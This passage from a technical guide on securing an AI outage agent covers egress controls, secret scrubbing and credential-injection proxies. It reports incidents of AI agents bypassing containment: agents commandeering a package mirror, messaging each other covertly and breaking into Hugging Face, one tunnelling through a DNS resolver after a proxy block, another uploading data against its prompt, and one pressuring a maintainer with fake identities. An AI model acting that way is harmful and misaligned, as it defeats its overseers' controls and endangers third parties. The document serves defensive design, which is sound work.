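| That system prompt and the tags together | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses and paths | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on web addresses | 23% | 0% |
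| Entropy filter on web addresses | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist scored perfectly because the researchers chose a test server that was not on the list. The test confirms that an allowlist blocks unlisted hosts, but it doesn't measure leaks through listed ones. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use a compromised legitimate site, or a trusted site that redirects visitors elsewhere.

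The results for the two content filters are harder to explain. Both filters act only after the model has requested a connection, yet the model made far fewer attempts when they were on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when a filter is monitoring them, but in the setup they describe, the model has no way to know about the filter before its first attempt. Blocking can't explain the entropy filter's score, because that filter had nothing to block.

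The filter's Shannon entropy threshold of 4 bits per character is another reason to doubt it. Shannon entropy measures how varied the characters in a string are, and a string of *n* characters can score at most log₂ *n* bits per character. A four-character fragment therefore can't score above 2, and the sample key printed in the paper scores only about 3.8 even when whole.

The 88% rate is not an estimate for current production agents, because the test used a small model, a secret in plain view, and a minimal system prompt. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the team tested only one model. Their counting method is more useful to the retailer than the rate. The retailer can put a fake password in a test log, let the agent investigate, and have the proxy record any request that contains the password.

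### An upload with no attacker

Data can leave without any planted instruction. In one of Microsoft's cases, Azure SRE Agent was supposed to interpret a screenshot in an alert. It had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read back the text. The network allowed this even though the agent's prompt prohibited it.

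The screenshot was a test image, so no customer data left. With a real alert, the agent could have uploaded a customer's data to a company Microsoft had never vetted. Microsoft has since set up default-deny egress at a boundary the agent cannot modify, which would stop the same upload.

Default deny would not help if the upload went to a site already on the allowlist. A filter that looks for hostile text would have found none, because the agent was trying to do its job. The operator should block the service and also give the agent an approved way to read images, since otherwise the agent still has a reason to look for another route.

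### The package mirror in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran each agent in its own container without direct internet access. Containers could get software packages only from an internal mirror running Artifactory. OpenAI chose this setup partly to keep the containers from contacting public registries.

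The mirror could make outside connections, and flaws unknown to its developer let agents direct those connections. Agents first reached the internet through the mirror in May. After agents overloaded it in early July, OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the mirror, removed a credential that the agents had shared, restricted the requests they could make, and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through the mirror again.

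From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the mirror. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and describe those tools as often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than the overall scale.

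Agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to post on the main message board. The mirror stored a trace of what each agent requested, and other agents could read the traces, so agents could post messages through their requests. An engineer who reviewed the permissions would probably have called them read-only.

Impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An outage agent could face a milder version of this problem if the allowlist omits something a diagnosis requires. The retailer should let the agent end an investigation without an answer and treat a series of refused requests as a reason to examine the run.

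OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the tests. Afterwards, it built an evaluation of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, reran it with a production harness and system prompt, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. The figure is preliminary and self-reported, and OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to Codex in another. OpenAI does not give the original rate or the number of runs.

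If the figure is right, production safeguards matter a great deal, but a rate of one per cent would still mean seven of 700 agents. The real number could be higher or lower because the agents influenced one another. A single agent that found a working credential could also share it with all the others.

### The resolver as an overlooked destination

OpenAI strengthened its network controls after the July attack, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got around them. The agent had to identify a blog post's author using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the proxy blocked the connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which carried a news agency's account of OpenAI's report.

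But the environment's DNS resolver could reach the public internet. The agent used it to exchange messages with an outside chatbot. After a successful trial, it sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task. The clues were not secrets, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones.

A DNS resolver that forwards any query is in effect a permitted destination, even if it isn't on the allowlist. OpenAI has since limited DNS queries to listed domains and record types (the kinds of data a reply may contain) and added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access. The retailer's container has no DNS, so its agent already can't use this route.

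Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A network control that only raises an alert leaves the connection open until someone intervenes.

### A public code host in the AISI runs

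The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that, in its July tests, AISI gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most that the models could do. The agents therefore had no allowlist to get around. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. The 19 unsanctioned actions that CIR Magazine reported came from ten of those runs.

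Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in a single run. The percentage is a weak guide to behaviour elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind.

That agent worked largely through GitHub, which many coding agents need. It proposed malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents. A hostname rule that allowed GitHub would have permitted much of this activity.

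The activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover it until 28 July, when its monitoring flagged traffic to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The GitHub traffic looked ordinary and had not triggered an alert. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the Tor alert. It is now adding fine-grained network controls to these tests, and evaluators will have to justify internet access instead of receiving it by default.

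OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried and failed to expose a server in its test environment through a public tunnelling service. An allowlist should exclude such services, because they let outsiders connect to a server inside a closed network over a permitted outbound connection.

### Tests, training runs and production

The cases differ in how closely they resemble a production agent behind an allowlist.

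| Case | Setting | Route out | Had the operator permitted the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Laboratory test with an invented secret | Request to the researchers' server | Yes, except in the runs with network defences |
| Microsoft | Its own agent, with a test image | Public text-recognition service | The network allowed it; the prompt did not |
| Hugging Face incident | Internal evaluation without production safeguards | Package mirror | Yes, but only for packages |
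| 20 September | Training run | DNS resolver | Yes, but not for outside messages |
| AISI | Evaluation with open internet and cyber filters off | Mainly a public code host | Yes, to fetch tools |

No case in the table is a confirmed leak of customer data from a production agent through an allowlisted destination, so the retailer can't use the table to estimate how likely such a leak is. The two OpenAI incidents are the closest matches, because the agents had restricted networks and used services that the operator had left reachable. But those agents were unusually persistent or being trained, and the July group was working on hacking tasks. An outage agent is less likely to attack its own package mirror, but it could if the mirror had the same flaws.

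### Remedies and their costs

Rules by method and path are the most direct improvement on a list of hostnames. They can let an agent download from one repository without letting it post to others. The retailer needs a decrypting proxy to enforce these rules and must maintain them regularly, since an API change can break a rule during an outage.

A rule that allows only read requests is safe only if the site doesn't let those requests change anything. From May 2026, OpenAI agents posted messages on a German programming wiki from an environment that OpenAI intended to be read-only, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes how some sites accept edits through read requests.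 A read-only rule therefore works for a few known hosts but not for the open web.

A package mirror is safer if engineers fill it in advance and it has no internet connection while agents use it. It should also keep no record that one agent can create and another can read. Somebody then has to select and update the packages, and an agent that needs a missing one must wait. The retailer's outage agent doesn't need a mirror, because it uses the same few tools every night. Engineers can install them when they build the container and leave the mirror off the allowlist. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research containers.

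The retailer should secure any remaining proxy or mirror as carefully as a server on the public internet, because the agent sending it input may be hostile. That means installing security updates quickly, switching off unused features, giving each agent its own credential and sending the logs to a separate machine. This takes engineers' time and requires a spare copy of the proxy so that updates don't interrupt the agent.

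Updates alone would not have protected OpenAI, because the developer didn't yet know about the flaws. A second firewall that the mirror can't change could have limited the connections available to an agent that had taken over the mirror. OpenAI now applies separate network controls to the sandbox and to the surrounding cluster. With two layers, engineers have two sets of rules to update, and when a legitimate request fails, they have to find out which layer blocked it.

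Volume limits protect large collections of data better than they protect passwords. Suppose the proxy allows 20 chat messages per investigation, with up to 4,000 characters each. At about one byte per character, copying a 10-gigabyte customer database would take 125,000 investigations, or nearly seven years at 50 a day, but a 40-character API key fits in one message. Limits can also interrupt the agent during the largest outages, when it has the most to report. Limits on traffic to the model provider have to be much looser, because the harness resends the context with every call.

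The strongest remedy separates the component that reads private data from the one that can send messages. The retailer could remove the agent's access to chat and have it fill in a form by choosing one of 40 services, one of 25 faults and one of five suggested repairs. Ordinary software would check the form and post it. These choices allow 5,000 possible forms, so each form can carry at most log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols contains 240 bits, so sending it would take at least 20 forms.

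Engineers would lose the agent's written explanation, which may be the most useful part of its work. As a compromise, the software could store the explanation in an internal system that only the on-call team can open, and post just the form to chat.

Even with separation, the model provider receives the logs unless the retailer hosts the model itself. The retailer can, however, remove the secrets from the text before sending it.

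## Scrubbing secrets from tool output before the model sees it

Scrubbing happens after a command returns its output and before the harness sends the next request to the model provider. For the outage agent, it has to remove the database password from the 200 log lines.

Log redaction and reply filtering also remove secrets, but at other points. Log redaction removes them when a service writes its log, so anyone who opens the stored copy can't see them. This also keeps them out of the logs the agent reads, but the agent reads process listings, configuration files and API responses too, and these don't pass through the logging system. A filter on the model's replies can keep the password out of the chat channel, but the provider has already received it by then.

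If the retailer discovers that the scrubber missed a password, it should change the password and remove the line containing it from the context, so that later calls don't send it again.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a scrubber for agent transcripts that can run in the harness, the layer that reads files, or a gateway in front of the model provider. Xia and Park prefer the harness, where the software can distinguish a command's output from the rest of the conversation. A gateway receives only the finished request, but it catches text that reached the context by another route, such as the alert itself. The retailer could scrub in both places, since its egress proxy already decrypts requests to the provider.

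### Printed output as a leak path

Programs print secrets during ordinary use. In agent session logs, Xia and Park found that a debugging command had listed the running processes, including one with an API key in its command line. The key was a fallback value for an environment variable, so it didn't have the `name=value` form that many scanners search for.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills leak credentials. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that extends an agent. The researchers searched a random sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace for code or text that handles credentials. They ran the 3,156 candidates in a sandbox with an agent and fake credentials, reviewed the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously, and confirmed problems in 520. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access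 tokens to the console. A developer testing that script alone would see the tokens in a terminal window, but an agent's harness captures them and puts them in the model's context.

Later work quotes the study's finding that printed output accounts for 73.5% of credential-leak issues. That figure covers only the issues that developers caused by accident (1,007 of 1,371). Including the 337 issues in deliberately malicious skills lowers the share to 59%.

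Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, found far fewer printed credentials in a different registry. They analysed the code of 48,682 skills, confirmed 22 leaks by hand, and estimated about 125 more from a sample. Together, these make up about 0.3% of skills, compared with about 2% in the study by Chen and colleagues. The methods explain part of the gap. Chen's team ran the skills, which reveals secrets that appear only at run time, and also counted skills that exposed a credential only after the team had planted hostile text.

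Neither study covers kubectl or a company's own logs, so neither gives a rate for the outage agent. But the second study supports checking the output instead of the code that prints it. Li and colleagues found six leaks in a sample of 100 skills where their tool had detected no sign of a credential near the print statement. In five of the six, the program read the secret in a different function or file. A scrubber doesn't have to trace that path, because the value is already in the text it searches.

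### Fixed formats and nearby keywords

Many services issue keys with a recognisable format, so a scrubber can find them with regular expressions. For example, an Amazon access key can start with AKIA, and a GitHub token with ghp_.

Pattern-based detection rules can fail because of a single character. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from a scanner's rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as a configuration file or a web address. The scanner, which Mishra wrote, detected at least 99.7% of the keys in ten ordinary contexts. When a key ended in a hyphen, the correct rule matched only 52% of the time. A general entropy check caught another 23%, and the scanner missed the rest.

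The cause was that five rules ended with a marker requiring a boundary between a letter or digit and some other character. There is no such boundary when a key ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark follows. In that case, rules for fixed-length keys missed the key entirely, and rules for variable-length keys usually matched all but the last character.

If a key's last character is equally likely to be any of 64 symbols, including the hyphen, the fault affects one key in 64. It doesn't affect one common kind of signed login token, because that token's last character can take only 16 values and the hyphen isn't one of them.

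Mishra found a different fault in Gitleaks, a widely used scanner. For six of the nine key types it detected, its rules accepted only certain characters after the key, so it missed any key followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. This matters for logs, where keys often appear in the middle of a web address. The retailer should test its rules on the output of its own commands. It should repeat the whole test after every change, because Mishra's first fix solved the hyphen problem but broke two rules in another context.

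A database password has no fixed format, so rules that match formats miss it. Other rules look for a word such as "password" or "token" near a value. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of false positives from such rules. One pattern flagged `pwd`, the Unix command that prints the current directory, as a password. Another tool searched for the word "gitlab" within 40 characters of a possible token and flagged part of the address of a GitLab help page. An agent that runs shell commands would often trigger the `pwd` false positive.

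### Matching the retailer's own secrets

The retailer keeps many of the secrets it wants to remove in a secret store, so a scrubber can search the output for those exact values. This finds the database password whatever its format or surrounding text, and it rarely raises a false alarm.

If the scrubber stores every secret it looks for, an intruder could find them all in one place. To reduce that risk, it can store only each secret's length and a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a separate key. The scrubber hashes every stretch of output that is the same length as a secret and compares the result with the stored hashes. The key also needs protection, because someone with both the key and the hashes could test guesses at weak passwords.

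Passwords that are short or ordinary words can match harmless text. If someone chose "checkout" as a password, the scrubber would blank out the checkout service's name throughout the log. The retailer should change such a password instead of exempting it from scrubbing. When a password changes, the scrubber needs the new value immediately and should keep the old one for a while, because old logs still contain it and some system may still accept it.

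Exact matching can't find a secret that isn't in the store, such as a customer's token or a key an engineer pasted into a configuration file, so it works best combined with format and keyword rules.

### Entropy and commit hashes

Some scanners flag any string that looks random. They usually measure this with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the distinct characters in the string, and *p* is each character's share of the string. In "aabb", each letter has *p* = 1/2, so H is 1 bit per character.

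A Git commit hash, which identifies one version of a program's code, has 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). If all 16 digits appeared equally often, each *p* would be 1/16 and H would be 4. But the counts in 40 random digits are uneven, so H is usually around 3.7. An API key made of 40 random hexadecimal digits has the same H on average, so no threshold can separate such keys from commit hashes.

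The formula also ignores the order of the characters. The sequence 0123456789abcdef scores exactly 4, which is more than any 40-digit commit hash can score. In a similar example from Basak's team, a random-looking string and the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString" both score about 4.1. In the benchmark the team used, more than 99% of the 66,690 candidates in the category that includes commit hashes were not secrets.

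Kubernetes output is full of harmless random strings that entropy rules can flag, such as request numbers and image digests, which identify the exact version of a container's software. These rules can also miss real passwords, since people often choose ones made of words. *AssetHarvester* (2024) reports that nine scanners each found less than 41% of 2,114 database secrets, and notes that some tools reject a secret because of its entropy score. The retailer should use entropy only to support another clue, such as a nearby keyword.

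### Trained classifiers

A trained model can use context that a pattern can't describe to find secrets. It has to run on the retailer's own machines, because sending the text to an outside model would leak any secrets in it.

Xia and Park added a small local model to their rules for finding sensitive filenames. On 30 test examples, the share of sensitive filenames found rose from 40% to 100%, though about one in six flagged names was harmless. The model took about 0.7 seconds per check, while the rules took about 14 microseconds to process an agent's turn. The software accepts a suggestion only if the flagged text appears in the input, which prevents the model from inventing a secret or rewriting the log but doesn't catch secrets the model overlooks.

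When Li's team used an LLM to judge possible printed credentials, 81% to 89% of the cases it accepted were real. But it missed five or six of the 22 confirmed leaks, so the team labelled every case by hand. A classifier like this can therefore add to what the other methods detect, but the retailer shouldn't let it overrule them.

### Scanner accuracy since 2023

A scanner's precision is the share of its alarms that are real secrets, and its recall is the share of real secrets that it finds.

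In 2023, Basak's team compared nine secret scanners on 818 public code repositories. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, 75%, but found only 36% of the distinct secrets. Gitleaks had the best recall, 88%, but fewer than half of its alarms were real secrets. Two commercial tools that used machine learning had precision of 25% and 1%.

More recent results look better but have limitations. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials from web applications. The best overall, SecretSifter, had 86.3% precision and 77.8% recall. The tool's own paper, *SecretSifter* (2026), acknowledges that its benchmark came from one organisation and that the tool's author developed some detection rules with prior knowledge of the credentials there. It also acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the figures because the test data contains real secrets.

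The results of Mishra's comparison varied with the test material. On artificial samples, Mishra's scanner raised 17 false alarms, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog, another common scanner, raised none. On 292,527 lines of real code, Mishra's scanner raised the fewest. TruffleHog's detection rate rose from 67% to 100% when several credentials appeared in the same file, because some of its detectors look for related values together. Mishra found no statistically significant difference in detection rate among the three tools and declined to rank them.

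All of these tests used source code or web applications, not the output of an agent's commands. The retailer needs its own test, with fake secrets planted in realistic logs and process listings.

### False alarms and missed secrets in numbers

Suppose the agent reads 10,000 log lines, five of which contain a secret (the figures here are invented). The scrubber catches 95% of secrets and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless lines. On average it raises

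5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct alarms

9,995 × 0.005 ≈ 50 false alarms.

Only about 9% of the alarms are real (4.75 of about 54.7). The scrubber seems accurate by either rate, but most of its alarms are false because harmless lines outnumber secrets by about 2,000 to one. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless lines instead, about half of its alarms would be real.

An engineer who had to read all those alarms would soon start ignoring them. A scrubber can act without anyone reading them, so the main harm from a false alarm is that the agent doesn't see a harmless value. Losing about 50 values in 10,000 lines may be acceptable, unless the agent needs one of them to diagnose an outage.

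Missed secrets are the greater danger. If 20 secrets pass through the scrubber and it catches each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

With 99% recall the chance is still 18%, and with 99.9% it is 2%. Combining two methods that each catch 95% would bring the chance down to about 5%, if their misses are unrelated.

In practice, misses are seldom independent. In Mishra's comparison, each scanner either caught every sample of a key type or missed every one. If the outage agent's 20 secrets were all copies of one database password, the scrubber would probably remove all of them or none. Adding a different method, such as exact matching, therefore helps more than adding another set of similar patterns.

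### Secrets in pieces, on several lines or in code

Some commands return their output in chunks. If a key starts in one chunk and ends in the next, a scrubber that checks each chunk separately cannot match the whole key. If the longest secret has *L* characters, the scrubber can hold back the last *L* − 1 characters of each chunk until the next one arrives. Waiting for the command to finish is simpler. The harness should also scrub long output before shortening it, because a cut through the middle of a key can leave a piece that no rule matches.

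A secret can also be split across separate commands. Xia and Park planted 852 fake credentials in 200 invented agent sessions, with 200 of the credentials split into pieces. Two simpler versions of their scrubber each leaked all 200 split credentials and no others, a leak rate of 23.5%. The full version, which records protected values and their fragments during a session, leaked none. Xia and Park designed both the scrubber and the test, so real output may contain splits they didn't anticipate.

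Private keys, the largest category of real secrets in Basak's benchmark, usually take up many lines between a BEGIN marker and an END marker. A scrubber that works line by line may remove the marker and leave the key. The scrubber should remove everything from the BEGIN marker to the END marker, or to the end of the output if the END marker is missing. Log systems add a timestamp to each line or join the lines with escape codes, so the scrubber has to undo this formatting before it searches.

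Encoding changes a secret's characters without protecting it. Kubernetes, for example, returns stored secrets in Base64, which anyone can decode. Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so a password inside a longer text has three possible encodings, depending on where in a group it starts. The scrubber can search for all three, ignoring the characters at each end that depend on the neighbouring text. It can also decode anything that looks like Base64 and check the result. Mishra didn't test encoded values but expects that doing so would reveal further faults.

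A script in the agent's container could disguise a secret in more ways than any scrubber can check, so scrubbing mainly protects against accidental exposure. Never giving the agent the credential is a safer defence against deliberate disguise.

### What to put in a secret's place

The text that replaces a secret affects what the agent can still work out. Suppose the checkout and payments services each have a password for the same database account in their settings. Payments can log in, but checkout can't because its password is old.

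| Replacement | Checkout's setting | Payments' setting | What the agent can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the value | empty | empty | Possibly that both passwords are missing, which is wrong |
| Generic label | [REDACTED] | [REDACTED] | Each service has some value |
| Typed placeholder | [DB_PASSWORD] | [DB_PASSWORD] | Each has a database password |
| Stable typed placeholder | [DB_PASSWORD_1] | [DB_PASSWORD_2] | The two passwords differ |

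Only the stable placeholders in the last row let the agent find the fault. Each one always stands for the same value, so the agent can tell when two values are equal without seeing either.

The scrubber can number the secrets in order of appearance or derive each placeholder from the secret itself. SlotGuard derives its placeholders for file paths, email addresses and similar private details from a keyed hash of the type and value, with a new key for each session. An unkeyed hash would be unsafe for passwords because the provider could hash common passwords and look for a match. Even a well-designed placeholder reveals some information, such as the kind of secret it replaced or the fact that two services share a password.

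Xia and Park's software replaces secrets such as keys with random strings of a similar form, rather than with labels, so commands and web addresses keep their normal structure. A label such as API_KEY can lead a model to conclude that the key is missing. However, an engineer reading the agent's report might mistake a random string for a real key and waste time trying to revoke it.

Some scrubbers keep a map from each placeholder to the original secret so they can restore the real value when the agent runs a command. This map holds every secret the scrubber has found, in usable form. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) keep the map only in memory and discard it after each request. If the program crashes, it can no longer restore the secrets in the reply, but they consider this better than leaving the map on disk.

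Restoring values creates another risk. A planted instruction could lead the agent to put a placeholder in a message to an outsider, and software without proper checks would fill in the real password. SlotGuard restores a secret only when a local tool call needs it and treats unknown placeholders as plain text. It rejected all 64 invalid restoration requests in one test but failed to contain one of 24 difficult inputs in a separate set. Xia and Park state that their system can't stop data theft by prompt injection. The outage agent only needs to compare passwords, so the retailer should use irreversible placeholders.

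### Eight techniques in LLM-Redactor

Agyemang's team compared redaction with seven other ways to keep private text from a model provider. They created 1,300 artificial prompts and marked the sensitive parts. The table covers the 300 prompts made from configuration files and code containing secrets, such as passwords and API keys. A leak here means a whole marked secret left the user's machine.

| Technique | How it works | Secrets leaked | Median time added |
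|---|---|---:|---:|
| A. Local model | A small model answers easy requests on the user's machine | 24.2% | 2.6 s |
| B. Redaction | Placeholders replace the secrets that patterns and a trained detector find | 16.2% | 0.02 s |
| C. Rephrasing, after B | A local model rewrites the prompt without identifying details | 21.4% | 2.5 s |
| D. Protected hardware | The provider's model runs in a sealed part of a processor | Not comparable | Under 0.1 s for the hardware check |
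| E. Split model | The first layers of the model run locally | Simulated | Simulated |
| F. Homomorphic encryption | The model computes on encrypted text | Simulated | About 5 s for a small classifier |
| G. Multi-party computation | Several servers each hold part of the input | Simulated | Simulated |
| H. Random noise, after B | Software swaps some words for similar ones | 24.4% | 0.02 s |

Protected hardware receives the full text by design, so the text's security depends on the hardware. Agyemang and colleagues only simulated E, F and G, and they estimate that practical homomorphic encryption for a moderately sized model is five to ten years away.

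Combinations C and H both leaked more than redaction alone, which is puzzling because neither rephrasing nor noise should bring back a secret that redaction has removed. The detector may have behaved differently between runs, which is a reason not to rely on small differences in the table.

Combining A and B reduced leaks to 4.2%, and adding C brought them to 3.6%. Most of that improvement came from sending fewer requests to the provider. The local model handled 75% of the prompts, and redaction's 16.2% leak rate on the remaining quarter gives about 4.1% overall. Redaction therefore leaked about as often as before on the prompts the provider received. The outage agent would benefit much less if its investigations were too hard for a small local model.

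Redaction can also leave parts of a secret behind. When the researchers counted any surviving piece of four or more characters as a leak, redaction's leak rate on these prompts rose to 31.8%. With patterns alone it was 52.1%, and the patterns missed every password. The retailer can improve on a general-purpose detector by adding rules for its own formats. In a separate group of prompts, one extra rule reduced the leak rate for employee numbers from 79.8% to zero.

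Redaction cut the text sent to the provider by 4.5%, which slightly lowers the model bill. A small model compared 50 pairs of answers and rated the answer to the original prompt above the answer to the redacted one in 80% of them. The same model wrote the answers, and it is much smaller than one a company would use to investigate an outage.

### What scrubbing costs an investigation

Xia and Park measured how replacing private values affects an agent's work, using 200 artificial tasks and four models. With the original text, the models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks. With generic labels in place of the private values, each model completed 2.5%. Typed placeholders raised the completion rate to 20.5% to 38.5%, and SlotGuard's method raised it to 89.5% to 100%.

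These figures probably overstate the harm from removing secrets alone, because the scrubbers in the test also replaced file paths, which an agent often needs to write a working command. To diagnose a full disk, the outage agent has to know which disk it is, but it usually doesn't need a password. The retailer should therefore scrub credentials strictly and leave paths and service names alone, unless they reveal something about a customer.

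Scrubbing can hide the cause of a failure when the secret itself is wrong. For example, a password copied carelessly into a configuration file may end in an invisible line break that makes logins fail, and the scrubber would hide that line break. The retailer can give the agent a small local tool that checks whether a stored password has stray whitespace or matches the one another service uses, and returns only yes or no. The tool should compare only secrets that the retailer has named in advance. If the agent could supply its own text for comparison, it could use the answers to guess a password.

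False alarms can do similar damage. If an entropy rule removes an image digest, the agent can't tell that the checkout service started to fail after an update. The retailer can exempt the digest field in Kubernetes output, where random strings are normal, and still check that field for exact matches with its stored secrets. Exempting every string of that shape would be simpler but would let through any key with the same shape.

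The scrubber should replace only the secret and keep the rest of the line, including its timestamp, so that an engineer can find the original in the log store if the agent's diagnosis seems wrong. It should also record which rule made each replacement, but not the value replaced. If one rule accounts for most of the replacements in a field that never holds secrets, engineers can correct it before the next outage.

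## Keeping credentials outside the agent

The cloud API token that the outage agent uses to look up disks is a given credential because the retailer supplied it for the agent's work. The database password in the checkout log is a discovered secret because the agent found it while reading the log. Belt also distinguishes "provided" from "discovered" secrets in *Credential-Blind Agentic Pentesting*.

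The retailer knows all the given credentials in advance and can keep them out of the agent's container. Discovered secrets are harder to keep out because they are in text that the agent has to read. The retailer can fix the software that prints them so that fewer appear, scrub those that still do, and rotate them (issue a new value and cancel the old one) so that leaked copies stop working.

*CredLeakBench* (2026) tested seven models and found that they disclosed credentials to illegitimate destinations, sometimes while monitoring an inbox when no user had asked them to log in anywhere. Having the model explicitly verify the destination could reduce leaks and help it finish legitimate tasks. A proxy can make that check in ordinary software on every request.

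### Adding the credential at the proxy

In credential injection, the agent sends a request with a dummy credential or none, and a proxy outside the container adds the real one. When the outage agent looks up the checkout disk, the request goes through five steps:

1. The cloud command-line tool reads a dummy token from its settings and puts it in the request's Authorization header.
2. The egress proxy decrypts the request, and rule 6 of its policy allows it.
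3. The proxy finds the credential assigned to compute.cloud.example, discards the header that the agent sent and writes a new one with the real token.
4. The proxy forwards the request to the cloud API.
5. The proxy searches the response for the real token, replaces any copy with the dummy and returns the result to the agent.

The dummy credential is needed because many tools refuse to start without one. Some agents also check its format when they start, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*, which describes such a proxy for Docker's agent sandboxes.

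The proxy needs a separate list of hosts for each credential. For the sandboxes it hosts, OpenAI keeps one list of hosts the sandbox may contact and another of hosts that may receive a particular secret. According to Anthropic, a masked credential in Claude Code can go to any host on the allowlist unless it has its own host list. With that default, if a request to the chat service contained the dummy for the cloud token, the proxy would replace it with the real token.

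The safety of the swap also depends on where in the request the proxy makes it. Docker's standard method overwrites only the authentication header, but its experimental method for unusual services replaces the dummy wherever it appears in the request. If an agent includes the dummy in text that the host publishes, the real secret could end up on a public page. Limiting the swap to one header on one host prevents this.

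Step 5 catches a credential when a service repeats the request's headers in an error message. It doesn't catch a new token that the service issues in its reply, because the proxy has never stored it. Docker's proxy masks tokens returned by a login, unless a sandbox's configuration turns this off.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential-injection system that their company sells in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. Code in the sandbox called GitHub without a credential and got an authenticated reply. Replies from three websites that echo requests contained no trace of the token, and all 16 checks gave the expected result. The team didn't test redirects or DNS rebinding. One connection failed because the system put the key in a header and the service expected it in the URL. The retailer should therefore test each of its five destinations before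 an outage.

Injection doesn't work for every kind of login. A program can't compute a valid signature with a dummy key, so OpenAI advises keeping signing keys in the customer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation. Claude Code's proxy can redo the signatures on most Amazon requests, but not on streaming uploads or pre-signed links. Databases usually don't use HTTP, so if the outage agent had to query the checkout database, a small service outside the container could hold the login and run a few approved queries. Anthropic recommends this arrangement as an alternative to decrypting traffic.

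The proxy's location affects how well it can confine the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that runs the proxy in a sidecar, a second container in the agent's pod. This setup removed credentials that an audit had found in start-up scripts and configuration files. But the containers in a pod share one network connection, and a Kubernetes network policy applies to the whole pod. A policy that lets the sidecar reach the cloud API therefore also lets the agent's container reach it directly. The retailer should run the proxy in a separate pod.

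### Misusing a permission without the key

An attacker who controls the agent can still use the key through the proxy. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach. The attacker didn't need to steal the token, so the same leak would have been possible if a proxy had added it to every GitHub request.

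Kenney's team scored each risk out of 25 before and after injection. The risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's judgments, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because a token that can delete disks can still delete them after it is moved to the proxy.

The retailer therefore has to narrow what the credential permits, and the proxy can narrow it further. Anthropic does both for Git in the cloud version of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the Git program in the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a separate, limited credential. The proxy verifies the credential, checks the contents of the operation (for instance, that the agent is pushing only to its assigned branch) and then attaches the real GitHub token. A manipulated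 agent could still push bad code to that branch, where a reviewer can reject it.

Keeping a key in a proxy limits what an attacker can do through prompt injection, even if the agent's permissions are no narrower. A stolen key works from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it. If the proxy holds the key, the attacker can misuse it only while steering the agent and only within the proxy's rules, and the proxy logs the misuse.

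### Fifteen minutes or ninety days

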